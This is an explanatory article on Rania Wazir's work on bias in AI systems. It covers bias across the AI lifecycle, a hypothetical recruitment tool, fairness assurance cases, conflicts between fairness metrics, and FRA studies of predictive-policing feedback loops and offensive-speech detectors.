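# Rania Wazir on measuring and mitigating bias in AI systems

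## Where bias enters an AI system, and how Wazir came to the question

Rania Wazir is a mathematician and data scientist in Vienna who works on finding and reducing bias in AI systems, meaning software that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict, rank, recommend or write. She argues that bias can enter a system at any stage, from the choice of its purpose to how people act on its results. In her view, no single test can show that a system is fair, because what counts as fair depends on how the system is used.

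Algorithms already help determine what people see in their social media feeds and who receives state benefits, according to *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Wazir led the research behind it.

### From charity work to standards committees

Wazir started in pure mathematics. Her company biography, *Rania Wazir, PhD*, lists degrees from Stanford and Brown, and the CV in Wazir (2022) gives her doctoral field as arithmetic geometry. She became a freelance data scientist in 2017. A year later she took over data4good, a Vienna Data Science Group initiative that approached more than 20 charities and social enterprises to match data science to their needs. She also analysed offensive posts on social media for Amnesty International Italy.

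In their charity work, Wazir and her colleagues meant to do good, but they had no way of measuring whether a product worked or what effect it had. "How do I know that it did actually end up doing something good," she asked in a podcast interview with the data company MOSTLY AI around 2023. She looked for specifications for checking AI products, which led her to standards work. She joined the Austrian standards committee on AI in 2019 and now represents Austria on the European and international committees.

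In 2021 Wazir led the consortium of data scientists, social scientists and lawyers that carried out the FRA study on predictive policing and offensive speech detection. From 2021 to 2024 she was technical lead of fAIr by design, an Austrian project to build a development process for non-discriminatory AI. Its funder, FFG, lists eight participating organisations, including Wazir's one-person business. The consultancy winnovation coordinated the project. Its founder, Gertraud Leimüller, started leiwand.ai in January 2022 with Wazir, who is its chief technology officer.

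leiwand.ai sells services in this area. Its page *We Make AI Trustworthy* offers businesses help with developing and deploying AI systems, and the funding record in FFG's *Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar* places the company's first product, a database-driven tool for spotting bias risks, in a fast-growing market. Wazir therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that bias needs attention at many stages. That is no reason to reject the idea, though it is a reason to look for support from people who do not share the interest.

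Much of the work is joint, so it matters who wrote each text. Wazir speaks for herself in the interview and in undated, apparently more recent statements on *Rania Wazir*, her profile page at StandICT.eu, a programme that funds experts' work on standards. A practical reason she gives there for writing standards on bias is that small firms seldom have the resources to research suitable methods on their own. *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, a 2024 workshop paper by Mira Reisinger and Wazir, colleagues at leiwand.ai, describes fAIr by design from the data scientists' side. The company's article on the FRA study, *Bias in Algorithms*, is unsigned and counts as the company's view. FRA drew on the consortium's findings, but the report and its recommendations are the agency's own. Committees agree the text of standards, so no single delegate is responsible for it. Wazir has also made her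 case in German, in a talk on fAIr by design on 8 December 2022, the day FRA published its report, and in a radio interview from July 2023. CBA, an Austrian audio archive and a partner in the project, holds both recordings.

### Bias, unwanted bias and discrimination

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats, or performs for, certain people, groups or things. It can be harmless or even necessary. In FRA's example, a model that sorts oranges from pears must lean towards labelling round, orange objects as oranges. The same passage of FRA's report, reproduced in the annex *Supplementary Materials*, explains that professions use the word differently. Statisticians mean a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, as when a sample of the population contains too many men. Lawyers and social scientists mean an inclination for or against people because of traits such as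 ethnic origin or religion.

Unwanted bias is bias that those responsible for a system, or the law, judge unacceptable for its use. The EU's AI Act divides the responsibility between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI* describes a draft European standard that Wazir is helping to write. Its scope note includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", but does not mention the people whom the system will be used to assess.

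Discrimination is narrower. It is unjustified worse treatment linked to a legally protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, age or disability. Suppose a phone company's software requires a deposit from customers on low incomes but not from high earners. The software is biased against poorer people, and many would call it unfair. EU equality law would not treat it as discrimination on that ground alone, because income is not among the six grounds listed in the EU treaty provision on discrimination. It might be discrimination if the rule affected women or one ethnic group much more heavily and the company could not justify it. *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a 2021 report that *Supplementary Materials* also quotes, makes the same distinction, using the example of an algorithm that favours the rich.

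Fairness has no comparable legal list. Reisinger and Wazir start from an ideal in the research literature, that no one should face prejudice or favouritism because of inherent or acquired characteristics. They then ask developers and the people concerned to turn this ideal into a definition for the specific case.

The AI lifecycle covers all the stages of a system, from the choice of its purpose through data, training and testing to use, monitoring and retirement. Wazir looks for bias at every stage. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, also covers every stage, as the summary in DIN's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* states. The agreement is not quite independent, because Wazir had been Austria's delegate to the working group responsible for the report, the one on trustworthiness, since May 2020.

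### A recruitment tool, stage by stage

Hiring suits this kind of analysis because people handle some steps and software handles others. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) analyzes a hypothetical hiring process in which an AI prescreener ranks candidates by how well they match the job requirements, and identifies possible unfair outcomes and remedies at each step. An invented example can extend this analysis to an AI system's lifecycle. In this example, a software firm (the provider) builds a tool that ranks applicants for store manager jobs, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) buys it.

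The chain wants good managers. No database has a column for that, so the developers need a stand-in, called the target, that the model can learn to predict. They choose "still in the job after two years, with no absence longer than three months". Women who took maternity leave now count as failures, though nobody intended it. A personnel officer would probably spot the mistake if the developers showed her the definition. Wazir first asks of any system what it is supposed to do and what function its makers optimised. She told MOSTLY AI that many people start building without working out who will use a system and whom it will affect.

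Choosing a different target would have introduced a different bias. The Swiss Federal Commission for Women's Issues, in EKF (2024), mentions models that estimate whether an application is likely to lead to a hire. Such a model learns from past recruiters' decisions, whether or not those decisions were sound. Amazon's recruitment tool, which became notorious in 2018, favoured men's applications.

Bias can also enter through the data, which are the provider's next concern. The provider receives ten years of the chain's personnel records. For most of that time the chain promoted its managers from the warehouse, where few women worked, so the model has few examples of women in the job to learn from. The records also don't show how the people the chain turned down would have done. Whoever exported the files may know this, but a developer who receives only a spreadsheet does not. Wazir therefore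 wants data to come with a record of who collected them, why, who paid for the work, and which population they came from.

The provider also wants to know which applicants have led a team, and pays people to read old CVs and mark "leadership experience". Most of them tick the box for a shift supervisor but not for someone who ran a parents' association. This labelling bias will lower the scores of applicants whose experience lies outside paid work. Wazir points out that people never label things in exactly the same way. She likes this in humans, but it causes trouble for machines, and a team that keeps no record of its labelling is pretending there was only one way to do it. Comparing the labellers' answers would show where they disagree, but not a blind spot they all share. A reader with a different background would have to point that out.

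In model design, bias can enter when developers compare models by overall accuracy. Suppose they choose between two models tested on 1,000 past managers, of whom 900 were under 50 when the chain hired them and 100 were older.

| | Errors among 900 younger people | Errors among 100 older people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 87.0% |
| Model B | 126 (14%) | 15 (15%) | 85.9% |

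The developers' rule selects Model A, although the model is wrong about older managers four times as often as about younger ones. The rule causes this bias, even if the data is flawless. The developers are also best placed to notice it, provided they know the managers' ages and count the errors for each age group separately.

The provider then compares the tool's accuracy for men and women, finds the two about equal, and stops testing. The records do not show who has a disability, so nobody checks whether a CV with a year lost to illness is ranked lower. The bias is already in the system, and the chosen tests miss it. An outside auditor might ask about the missing check. So might a "challenger", Reisinger and Wazir's term for a technical or non-technical participant who joins the development to point out what is unclear and could lead to unfairness.

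The chain puts the tool into use and likes it enough to rank apprenticeship applicants with it as well. Many of these applicants learned German recently and describe their schooling in words that rarely occur in the CVs of long-serving managers, so the tool ranks them low. The EU's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2020), another text in *Supplementary Materials*, describes how bias can arise this way, when people use a system in contexts its designers did not anticipate or for audiences they did not consider. The chain's recruiters can notice the change, but the provider may never hear of it.

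Finally, bias can enter when someone acts on the ranking. A recruiter with 200 applications and one free afternoon reads only the top 20. She formally makes the decision, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 180. The AI Act calls such over-reliance automation bias and aims to keep the people who oversee high-risk systems aware of it. The recruiter can also do harm by overruling the tool only for applicants who remind her of herself. Her manager could find either pattern by comparing rankings with decisions, but a rejected applicant hardly could, since he sees only his own case. If the provider later retrains the tool on the people the chain hired with its help, the tool's outputs shape its new training data. The FRA study simulated this kind of feedback loop for police patrols.

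### Why a check of the finished model misses several of these

Developers usually check a model by running it on past cases kept out of training and comparing its predictions with the records. This assumes that the records are correct. A model that gives lower scores to women who took maternity leave will therefore do well on the check, because the target scores them lower too. The check misses bias in the labels on leadership experience for the same reason. The test cases also leave out the apprentices and the recruiter with her one afternoon. Of the seven entry points, the check reliably catches only the arithmetic of model A, and only if someone has split the results by age.

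Checking the output helps but is not enough, even if any bias that matters eventually shows up there. If the provider compared selection rates, the share of each group that gets onto the shortlist, the effect of the maternity rule might well become visible, because those rates do not depend on the faulty target. But the provider would have to think of comparing the right groups, and the rates alone would not show where a difference came from or whether it was justified. A check before launch also cannot measure what recruiters will do afterwards.

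*Fair by design* (2024), by a group unconnected with the Austrian project of almost the same name, reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. Its example is a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are at risk of developing high blood pressure within six months. Test records can show that the system stayed within the chosen statistical measures of fairness, but the claim that the developers chose appropriate measures needs its own support, so the paper's argument starts at the design phase. This is useful support for Wazir because the group has no stake in her company. Like the constructed hiring process in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, though, the paper identifies places where bias can enter without measuring how much each contributes in practice. A firm with a small budget would want to know that before deciding where to look first.

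### Prejudice learned from people

Wazir acknowledges the role of data in bias. In the interview she recounts giving a chatbot an analogy to complete: Daniel is to secretary as Sue is to what? The chatbot answered, "Dan is to executive as Sue is to secretary." The answer contradicted what she had said about Daniel's job and followed the stereotype. Still, she thinks it is a little unfair to call such a system sexist. "It's trained on our data, we are biased," she said, and added, "We taught it." One answer from a chatbot of that period proves little about current models, but it illustrates what she means by learned prejudice.

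FRA's report also links discrimination by algorithms mainly to prejudices in the data. leiwand.ai's *Bias in Algorithms* states that bias "is not just based on training data" but also on developers' decisions, the situation of use, and how people interpret and act on the results. The wording is the company's, but Wazir made a similar point to MOSTLY AI, saying that an AI system does not operate in a vacuum and that one has to ask how the system and its environment affect each other.

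The supermarket chain could not make the tool trustworthy just by removing prejudice from its records. Even with perfect records, the tool would count maternity leave as failure, the developers would prefer model A, and the recruiter would stop reading at number 20.

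## Deciding what fair means for a particular use

Wazir wants teams to state what a system is for, who will use it, whom it will affect, and what treating those people fairly would mean before they pick a fairness metric. Such a metric is a number that compares the system's decisions or errors between groups. She told MOSTLY AI that identifying users and affected people matters for product quality as well as fairness. Defining fairness is harder because people disagree about it.

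Women are still less likely than men to receive funding. A "fair" system for funding decisions, for example, could approve both sexes at the same rate, or it could treat a woman exactly as it would treat a man with the same application. It cannot do both if women's and men's applications differ on average. Choosing between these meanings of fairness is a political question, according to a researcher named Prem in *Tackling AI bias*, an article in the University of Vienna's Rudolphina. Developers usually make the choice, according to the article.

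### The fAIr by design project

fAIr by design was an attempt to give developers a procedure for this. FFG's funding record, *Fair by design*, describes the intended results as a process model and a toolbox for avoiding discrimination while a system is still in development. Wazir's business and winnovation worked with the University of Vienna, the Technical University of Vienna, CBA, the scheduling software firm rotable, Speedinvest Heroes Consulting and Intact.

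The record lists five planned use cases. Wazir mentioned four in the interview. They covered health, transport and public radio, and included some mathematical optimisation that not everyone would call AI. Reisinger and Wazir report on three development teams.

### How an assurance case works

The project's main method was the assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims, each backed by evidence. Safety engineers have used the method for decades. In 2021 Hauer, Adler and Zweig, in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed using it for fairness. Wazir worked on applying the method. She did not co-write that paper or the 2023 conference paper on lessons from the method, by Hauer, Müller-Kress and colleagues, including her co-founder Leimüller.

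A team starts with a main claim, for example that a system is fair enough for a stated use. It divides this into sub-claims and writes down why they would together establish the main claim and what they assume. It keeps dividing until it can support each sub-claim directly with evidence, such as a test result, a specification or a description of a procedure. The challengers whom Reisinger and Wazir bring into development can help clarify what data, tests and metrics this requires. Reisinger and Wazir want the team to agree at the start which metrics apply, what thresholds the system must meet, who will run the tests, and what the team will do if the system misses a threshold.

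Hauer's doctoral thesis, *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, defended in December 2024, gives the most detailed account of the method in use. It describes the case built for rotable, whose software plans the hospital placements of doctors in training. The project members first interviewed students, doctors and hospital administrators. Students wanted the planners to take their preferences seriously, tell them early where they would go, and keep them at one hospital for a guaranteed minimum period. They also wanted to finish training in about the same time as other students, to know how the plans were made, and not to be disadvantaged because of gender, language or personal connections. A metric comparing men with women would have covered only a small part of these concerns.

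Seven people then built the case, two each from winnovation, Wazir's business and rotable, with Hauer as facilitator. The winnovation members wrote a first draft with one sub-claim for each meaning of fairness, and met Hauer every three weeks to revise it. The technical experts, from Wazir's business, joined these meetings later, when discussion turned to how to produce the evidence.

The finished case had about 20 steps of reasoning, 70 sub-claims and 80 required pieces of evidence, though only about 30 of those were distinct. Half the evidence was not yet available because the software lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for students to comment on their plans. About a quarter concerned things rotable had not originally planned to provide. The exercise therefore gave the developers specific work to do. Hauer's involvement ended at this point, and he reports no measurement of whether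 the placements became fairer.

Researchers outside the project have also adopted the method. Katell, Polo and colleagues (2024), who wrote the study of diabetes patients, built a framework and tool around it because they thought most work on fairness focused too narrowly on statistics. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, favour "dynamic" cases, in which oversight continues until the system is retired.

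### An assurance case for the recruitment tool

The supermarket chain's ranking tool illustrates this, with invented thresholds. The main claim is that the tool is fair enough to help recruiters shortlist applicants for store manager jobs. The claim doesn't cover ranking apprentices, so the chain would need a new case before using the tool for them. The reasoning is that applicants can lose out through the target, through the ranking, or because nobody corrects a mistake.

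| Sub-claim | Evidence | Threshold | Action if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target does not penalise parental or sick leave | Written definition, with a personnel officer's review | No such leave counts as failure | The provider changes the target and retrains the model |
| Qualified women and men have similar chances of reaching the shortlist | True positive rates by sex, from past applications | Gap of at most 5 percentage points | The chain delays the launch while the provider finds the cause |
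| The shortlist does not largely exclude either sex | Selection rates by sex | Lower rate at least 80% of the higher | The chain justifies the gap or does not use the tool |
| Applicants can contest a rejection | Trial of the complaints procedure | A recruiter rereads every contested CV within ten working days | The chain suspends the tool |

The 80% figure comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that a protected group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Fairness researchers now use the rule widely, but it would not decide a case under European law.

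The chain would need the provider's help with the evidence. In *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the tools they use to process personal information, even if they did not build them. It suggests asking developers which demographic groups they trained a model on, whether they have found bias, and what fairness tests they have run.

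Someone from the works council, which represents the staff, might ask whether a tool can meet both the second and third thresholds in the table, and who decided which past applicants were "qualified".

### Why one metric cannot settle the matter

This example is also an illustration, not Wazir's. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and the records list 60 people in A and 30 in B as qualified. A "matching tool" selects exactly those 90 people. An "equal-share tool" selects 45 from each group, taking those listed as qualified first.

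Besides the selection rates, the table gives each tool's true positive rate, the share of a group's qualified members that the tool selects.

| | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tool | 60% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal-share tool | 45% | 45% | 75% | 100% |

If A were the men and B the women, the matching tool would meet the chain's threshold for true positive rates but fail the one for selection rates, because the women's rate of 30% is half the men's 60%. The equal-share tool would do the reverse. It passes over 15 qualified people in A and selects 15 people in B who are unqualified according to the records.

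The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. A group's selection rate is made up of the qualified people the tool selects and the unqualified people it selects by mistake:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects. Suppose a tool has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then gives:

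gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the matching tool this is 0.3 × (1 − 0), the 30-point gap in the table. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same result and gives a hypothetical bank as an example. The bank's model preselects 30% of the applicants who would repay a mortgage and 30% of those who would not, among both younger and more experienced workers. The model satisfies all of these comparisons, but it identifies who would repay no better than a random draw.

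A tool can still equalise selection rates and true positive rates if its false positive rates differ. In the example, that would mean rejecting some qualified people in B and selecting unqualified people from B in their place, which doesn't seem to benefit anyone.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers on educational and employment tests found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. The dispute returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended equally often whatever their group.

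Both could be right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score cannot also have the same average for qualified people in both groups and the same average for unqualified people in both groups, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. For the applicants above, calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If unqualified people average x and qualified people average y in both groups, then 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 for group A and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which requires perfect prediction.

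In 2017, Chouldechova published a related proof that calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ. Smola and Smola credit Barocas and colleagues (2023) with showing that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration all conflict with one another under the same condition.

Smola and Smola go further and prove that no finite list of such criteria can certify a system as fair. If two groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison will show a difference, even when the base rates are equal. This supports Wazir's view that one test is not enough, though it relies on a very demanding definition of fairness, under which any detectable difference between groups counts as unfair. They also show that approximate fairness is achievable, so a company cannot use the theorem as an excuse for not testing.

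### Who counts as qualified

The example so far relies on the records being right. Suppose 15 qualified people in B were wrongly recorded as unqualified. Group B then has 45 qualified people, and the matching tool selects 30 of them. Its actual true positive rate for B is 67%, although the rate calculated from the records is still 100%.

The equal-share tool now looks better. If it filled its last 15 places in B at random, it would select about three of the wrongly recorded people on average. Its actual true positive rate for B would then be about 74%, close to the 75% in A. A team that trusted its records would have rejected this tool because it appeared to treat the two groups' qualified applicants unequally.

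Selection rates avoid this problem, as they did with the maternity rule. Bargh and colleagues consider that a practical advantage but advise checking base rates before relying on equal selection. Data can also mislead after someone has tried to correct them. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data appeared to produce parity on the usual measures. Data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

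Correcting the records requires asking how the employer came to regard some people as qualified. Wazir sat on a panel that discussed this on 22 May 2026 at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels. CPDP's *Toward a Standard for Fair AI-driven Recruitment* lists the Norwegian University of Science and Technology as the panel's organiser. Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* reports that a key message from the speakers collectively was that bias in recruitment also comes from organisational cultures, historical inequalities, the structure of the labour market and assumptions about who makes a suitable candidate. The speakers wanted worker representatives, equality bodies, civil society and affected communities to help write the standards.

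For the supermarket chain, this would mean examining why it promoted managers from the warehouse before choosing a threshold for the tool.

### What three development teams learned

Reisinger and Wazir head one of their lessons "You think you know what fairness means – until you ask others". They advise developers to seek out ethicists, community representatives and regulators, partly because doing so shows whether the product meets a market need. They found a published checklist of ethical questions for data science useful when teams returned to it repeatedly. It also helped show how experienced a partner was with data and machine learning.

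That experience mattered because some companies found it hard to build the knowledge needed to judge data quality, run systematic evaluations and test parts of a model. The authors recommend dealing with this at the start and dividing responsibility clearly between senior management and developers. Progress also depended on a partner's willingness to spend time and money. A small firm could therefore agree on a sensible definition of fairness but be unable to test for it.

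The evidence is limited, as the paper is short and gives no before-and-after measurements for the three systems. The partners were small companies, start-ups and cultural or non-profit organisations. Reisinger and Wazir write that they could not work with larger, more established organisations, which may have better data management but face other difficulties. The planned consortium in the FFG record had included one large enterprise.

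*Introduction and background*, from the separate EU project AEQUITAS, describes workshops that assessed a recruitment dataset and recommendation tool at Adecco, a large staffing company, against the principles of the AI Act. The workshops show that a large company will take part in such an exercise, but they do not test the Austrian method because AEQUITAS used its own.

### Could a company choose a convenient definition?

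If every project defines fairness for itself, a company can choose the definition its product already meets. The seller of the matching tool could advertise equal true positive rates and leave out the selection rates. It would have plenty of measures to choose from, since Hauer, Adler and Zweig put the number of fairness measures in computer science at about 20. Their running example is a job application system that should be "fair enough" to minimise the risk of lawsuits. That goal protects the company but does little for an applicant with good grounds to complain and no money for a lawyer.

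Wazir's description of the task in the interview also allows for this, since she speaks of finding out what fair means "for my company, for my values, for this context". As a safeguard, she says the company should disclose its definition and the reasons for its decisions, involve the people affected, and let others check that it kept to the definition.

This would make the seller's omission easier to spot, because a buyer who saw the definition could ask for the selection rates. The assurance case also helps, because Hauer, Adler and Zweig require the team to justify its choice of metrics with evidence and want members of all the groups concerned to contribute examples of unfair situations. Agreeing on thresholds before testing makes them harder to change afterwards, at least if someone outside the company has a dated copy.

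However, checking that a company followed its definition does not show that the definition was good. Wazir accepted that a system can be transparent without being fair. She said a company might admit that it found bias and did nothing, and the consumer could then decide whether to use the product. Job applicants seldom have that choice. She also said that nobody has to disclose all their documentation, and that companies would mostly assess themselves under the AI Act, which was still unfinished at the time.

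The rotable project had similar limits. Hauer's thesis gives only an overview of the finished assurance case, for confidentiality reasons. The team interviewed students, but people from the consultancy winnovation represented them while the team built the case. Readers of the thesis cannot tell whether the students' concerns remained in the case after it was revised.

Any company's definition of fairness must at least meet the minimum set by discrimination law. Beyond that, much depends on whether the people consulted can veto the definition. A works council or an equality body might reject the supermarket chain's definition before the chain bought the tool. The assurance case method would bring their objection into the discussion, but it would not give them a veto.

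## Testing data and models for bias

Before the supermarket chain can test how its tool treats qualified women, it needs data it can trust. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that she would ask where data came from, whether they include personal data, whether the collectors had the necessary permissions, and how they processed the data. If people labelled the data, she wants to know who they were, what instructions they followed and how their work was checked. The answers can be recorded in published templates such as "datasheets for datasets". She thinks developers and auditors need this detail, while consumers need to know that the right people received it.

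The answers help a developer decide whether a dataset suits a purpose and whether it can be combined with another. For example, in a study that FRA designed, Wazir's consortium used four collections of social media posts to train models that detect offensive speech. FRA's report *Bias in Algorithms* describes the collections.

| Collection | Posts used | Labelled offensive | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
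| English, from Twitter | 91,633 | 27% | People recruited online |
| Italian, from Facebook and Twitter | 40,236 | 25% | Trained Amnesty volunteers |
| German, on offensive language, from Twitter | 15,410 | 33% | One of the researchers |
| German, on hate speech in journalism, from Twitter | 26,953 | 2% | Annotators, after automated sampling |

The two German collections use different labels, "offence" and "hate speech", so a post that was rude but not hateful could count as offensive in one and harmless in the other. The consortium combined them anyway because the German data were limited in size and quality. FRA warns in its own report that inconsistent labelling makes it impossible to combine datasets, so the German results warrant some caution. The Italian posts came from Amnesty's "Barometro dell'Odio" project, for which Wazir had led the social media analysis.

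Labels can also hide disagreement. If five people read each post and the team keeps only the majority view, a post that three found offensive gets the same label as one that offended all five. If the post was about Muslims and the only two Muslim readers were outvoted, the label records the opinion of the people less well placed to judge. Having several people label each post helps only if the team keeps their separate answers. Labellers' working conditions matter too. ALAIT's *AI-Based Offensive Speech Detection in Social Media*, from an Austrian research project on trust in AI, describes poorly paid workers in the Global South who label distressing material with little protection.

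### Why a large dataset can still mislead

leiwand.ai's article *Bias in Algorithms* names both data quality and representativeness as sources of bias. Data quality concerns whether the entries are correct, while representativeness concerns whether they cover the people and situations the system will be used for. A collection of sharp, correctly labelled photographs is high-quality data, but if most of them show men, a face detector trained on it may work badly for women.

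A larger dataset can still be unrepresentative or have biased labels. If labellers wrongly mark one in ten harmless posts in some dialect as offensive, 1,000 such posts will contain 100 errors and 10,000 will contain 1,000. The English collection has more than 90,000 posts, but they all come from Twitter in 2018. Researchers relied on Twitter because it was easier to access than other platforms, and nobody knew how well it represented social media in general. The collection's labels may also be faulty, because posts that were more likely to be in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, were also more likely to be labelled offensive.

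Police records can mislead even when every entry is correct. Victims usually report car theft because they want to claim insurance, while fraud often stays hidden. The records also depend on where the police were looking.

### How police records can feed on themselves

In a hypothetical city, two districts have the same amount of crime, but old records list 55 crimes in the first and 45 in the second. A program sends all patrols to the district with more recorded crime, where they log 10 crimes a round. The second district's total doesn't change because nobody patrols it. After ten rounds, the records list 155 crimes in the first district and 45 in the second. Every entry describes a real crime, yet the first district now appears to have more than three times as much crime as the second.

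The consortium simulated this kind of feedback loop in an invented city, where it could set the true crime rate, the share of crimes that residents reported, the distribution of patrols, and the chance that a patrol would notice a crime. The researchers assumed about 200 crimes of one type a month, of which the police recorded a third. A police visit made detection five times as likely. Surveys in Germany and Spain suggested a reporting rate of about 20%, but the researchers also tried other rates, including zero.

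In the first simulation, two districts had equal crime, but one started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. A simple rule assigned patrols in proportion to recorded crime. The split stayed at 20 to 80 throughout, so the rule neither corrected the imbalance nor made it worse. This makes sense if patrols are the only source of records, because the district with 20% of the patrols then records 20% of the crimes and gets 20% of the patrols again.

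The researchers then used naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, to predict where crime would occur. From the same starting conditions, it took about 40 weeks for the second district to receive every patrol. When the two districts started with equal crime and equal patrols, one still ended up with every patrol. Which one was a matter of chance, and in ten runs it was each district five times. The process took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

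The simple rule could run away too, if the districts differed in true crime and residents reported few crimes or none. A simplified calculation shows why. If the rule uses only the latest patrol records, then each round:

new ratio of patrols = old ratio of patrols × ratio of true crime

If the first district has 10% more crime and patrols start out equal, the ratio of patrols after 24 rounds is 1.1 to the power of 24, or nearly 10 to 1. The first district then gets about 91% of the patrols. Reports from residents slow this down because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. But the district with less crime could receive most of the patrols if its residents reported crime more than twice as readily and true crime was nearly equal. The same could happen if its crime was easier to see.

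The second simulation used 25 neighbourhoods and a more complex model adapted from earthquake research. The published version of this model is associated with the policing product PredPol. True crime was equal everywhere, but five neighbourhoods had higher past records. Each day the program sent most patrols to the five neighbourhoods with the highest predictions. After 365 simulated days, the predictions had risen for the five with higher past records and fallen for the others. In another run, the records matched true crime exactly at the start, so an audit of them would have found nothing wrong, but after a year the model still overestimated crime in the top neighbourhoods.

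Unlike in a real test, the researchers knew the true crime rate and could compare the patrols with it. But the simulation fixed the amount of crime, so patrols never deterred anyone, and no officer could question a prediction. The consortium also could not check its results against commercial systems, because their makers keep them secret. The results from the 40 simulated weeks are therefore not a forecast for any city. But the same mechanism can operate in any system that learns from cases it selected itself. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

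### Changing one word in a sentence

The consortium's other experiment tested whether a model treats a sentence differently when it mentions a different group. Most companies do not open their offensive speech detectors to outsiders, so the researchers built their own. They trained three types of model in each of three languages:

- Model 1 counts the words in a text and ignores their order.
- Model 2 uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, and a neural network.
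- Model 3 adapts BERT, a language model that other researchers had already trained on a large body of text and that takes neighbouring words into account.

Next, they wrote nine sentence templates, such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]", and filled the gaps with terms for different groups. The English test had more than 7,300 sentences, and the researchers judged about half of them offensive. The German and Italian tests were twice as long because they used both feminine and masculine forms. Together, the nine models made over 110,000 predictions. Since the rest of each sentence stayed the same, any difference in the score came from the term.

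The ordinary check, on posts kept out of training, gave a much better impression of the English models than the invented sentences did.

| Language | Accuracy on real posts | Accuracy on invented sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93–94% | 70–76% |
| German | 48–83% | 53–68% |
| Italian | 76–85% | 60–68% |

The German version of model 2 did little better on the invented sentences than tossing a coin, which would get about 50% right. The researchers retrained it ten times and got widely varying results, but could not establish why.

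The false positive rate here is the share of harmless sentences that a model flags as offensive. Averaged over the three English models, it was 60% for terms relating to Muslims, 51% for "gay" and 38% for "Jew". In Italian, it was between 66% and 85% for Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. In German, "refugee" had the highest rate, and model 3 flagged practically every sentence containing the word.

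The English models missed only about 11–20% of the offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, but about half of those about most other groups. A platform with careful human reviewers might accept many false alarms to catch more abuse, but on a platform that deletes posts automatically, false alarms stop people from mentioning their own religion.

The simplest template shows how much the models' ratings depended on language. The figures are the average probability the three models gave that the sentence was offensive.

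| "I am …" | English | German (feminine / masculine) | Italian (feminine / masculine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 18% / 21% | 43% / 34% |
| Jewish | 33% | 19% / 18% | 47% / 67% |
| Muslim | 72% | 21% / 23% | 90% / 78% |

The German models look the fairest here, but the highest of the three scores was 48% or 49% for every German sentence. At least some of this evenness may come from a model that could hardly tell sentences apart, in which case the equal scores would not be evidence of fairness.

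Gender made a small difference overall. Masculine forms lowered the average score by one percentage point in German and by about 3% in Italian. Individual models differed more, and in opposite directions. In Italian, model 2 wrongly flagged 63% of harmless sentences with masculine terms and 55% with feminine ones, while model 3 wrongly flagged 27% with masculine terms and 40% with feminine ones. The German models showed the same reversal. Model 1, which learned only from the labelled posts, had almost no gap in either language. The researchers therefore traced the differences to the ready-made embeddings and language models, which can introduce a bias that is absent from the buyer's own data.

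### What swapping words does not find

A swap test covers only the terms that testers think to include. In the German test, the consortium would have missed the models' reaction to "refugee" if it had tried only nationalities and religions. Swap tests also work poorly for characteristics that a text reveals indirectly. If the provider of the supermarket's recruitment tool changed "Anna" to "Thomas" on a CV, the ranking might stay the same even though the tool was marking the applicant down for her years at a girls' school.

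Dialect and style are even harder to test, because testers can't change them by swapping a single word. The consortium therefore returned to real English posts and used another tool to estimate how likely each was to be in African American English. It then counted how many harmless posts the models flagged.

| Likelihood of African American English | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
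| Lowest | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 4.4% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Highest | 6.2% | 5.1% | 5.6% |

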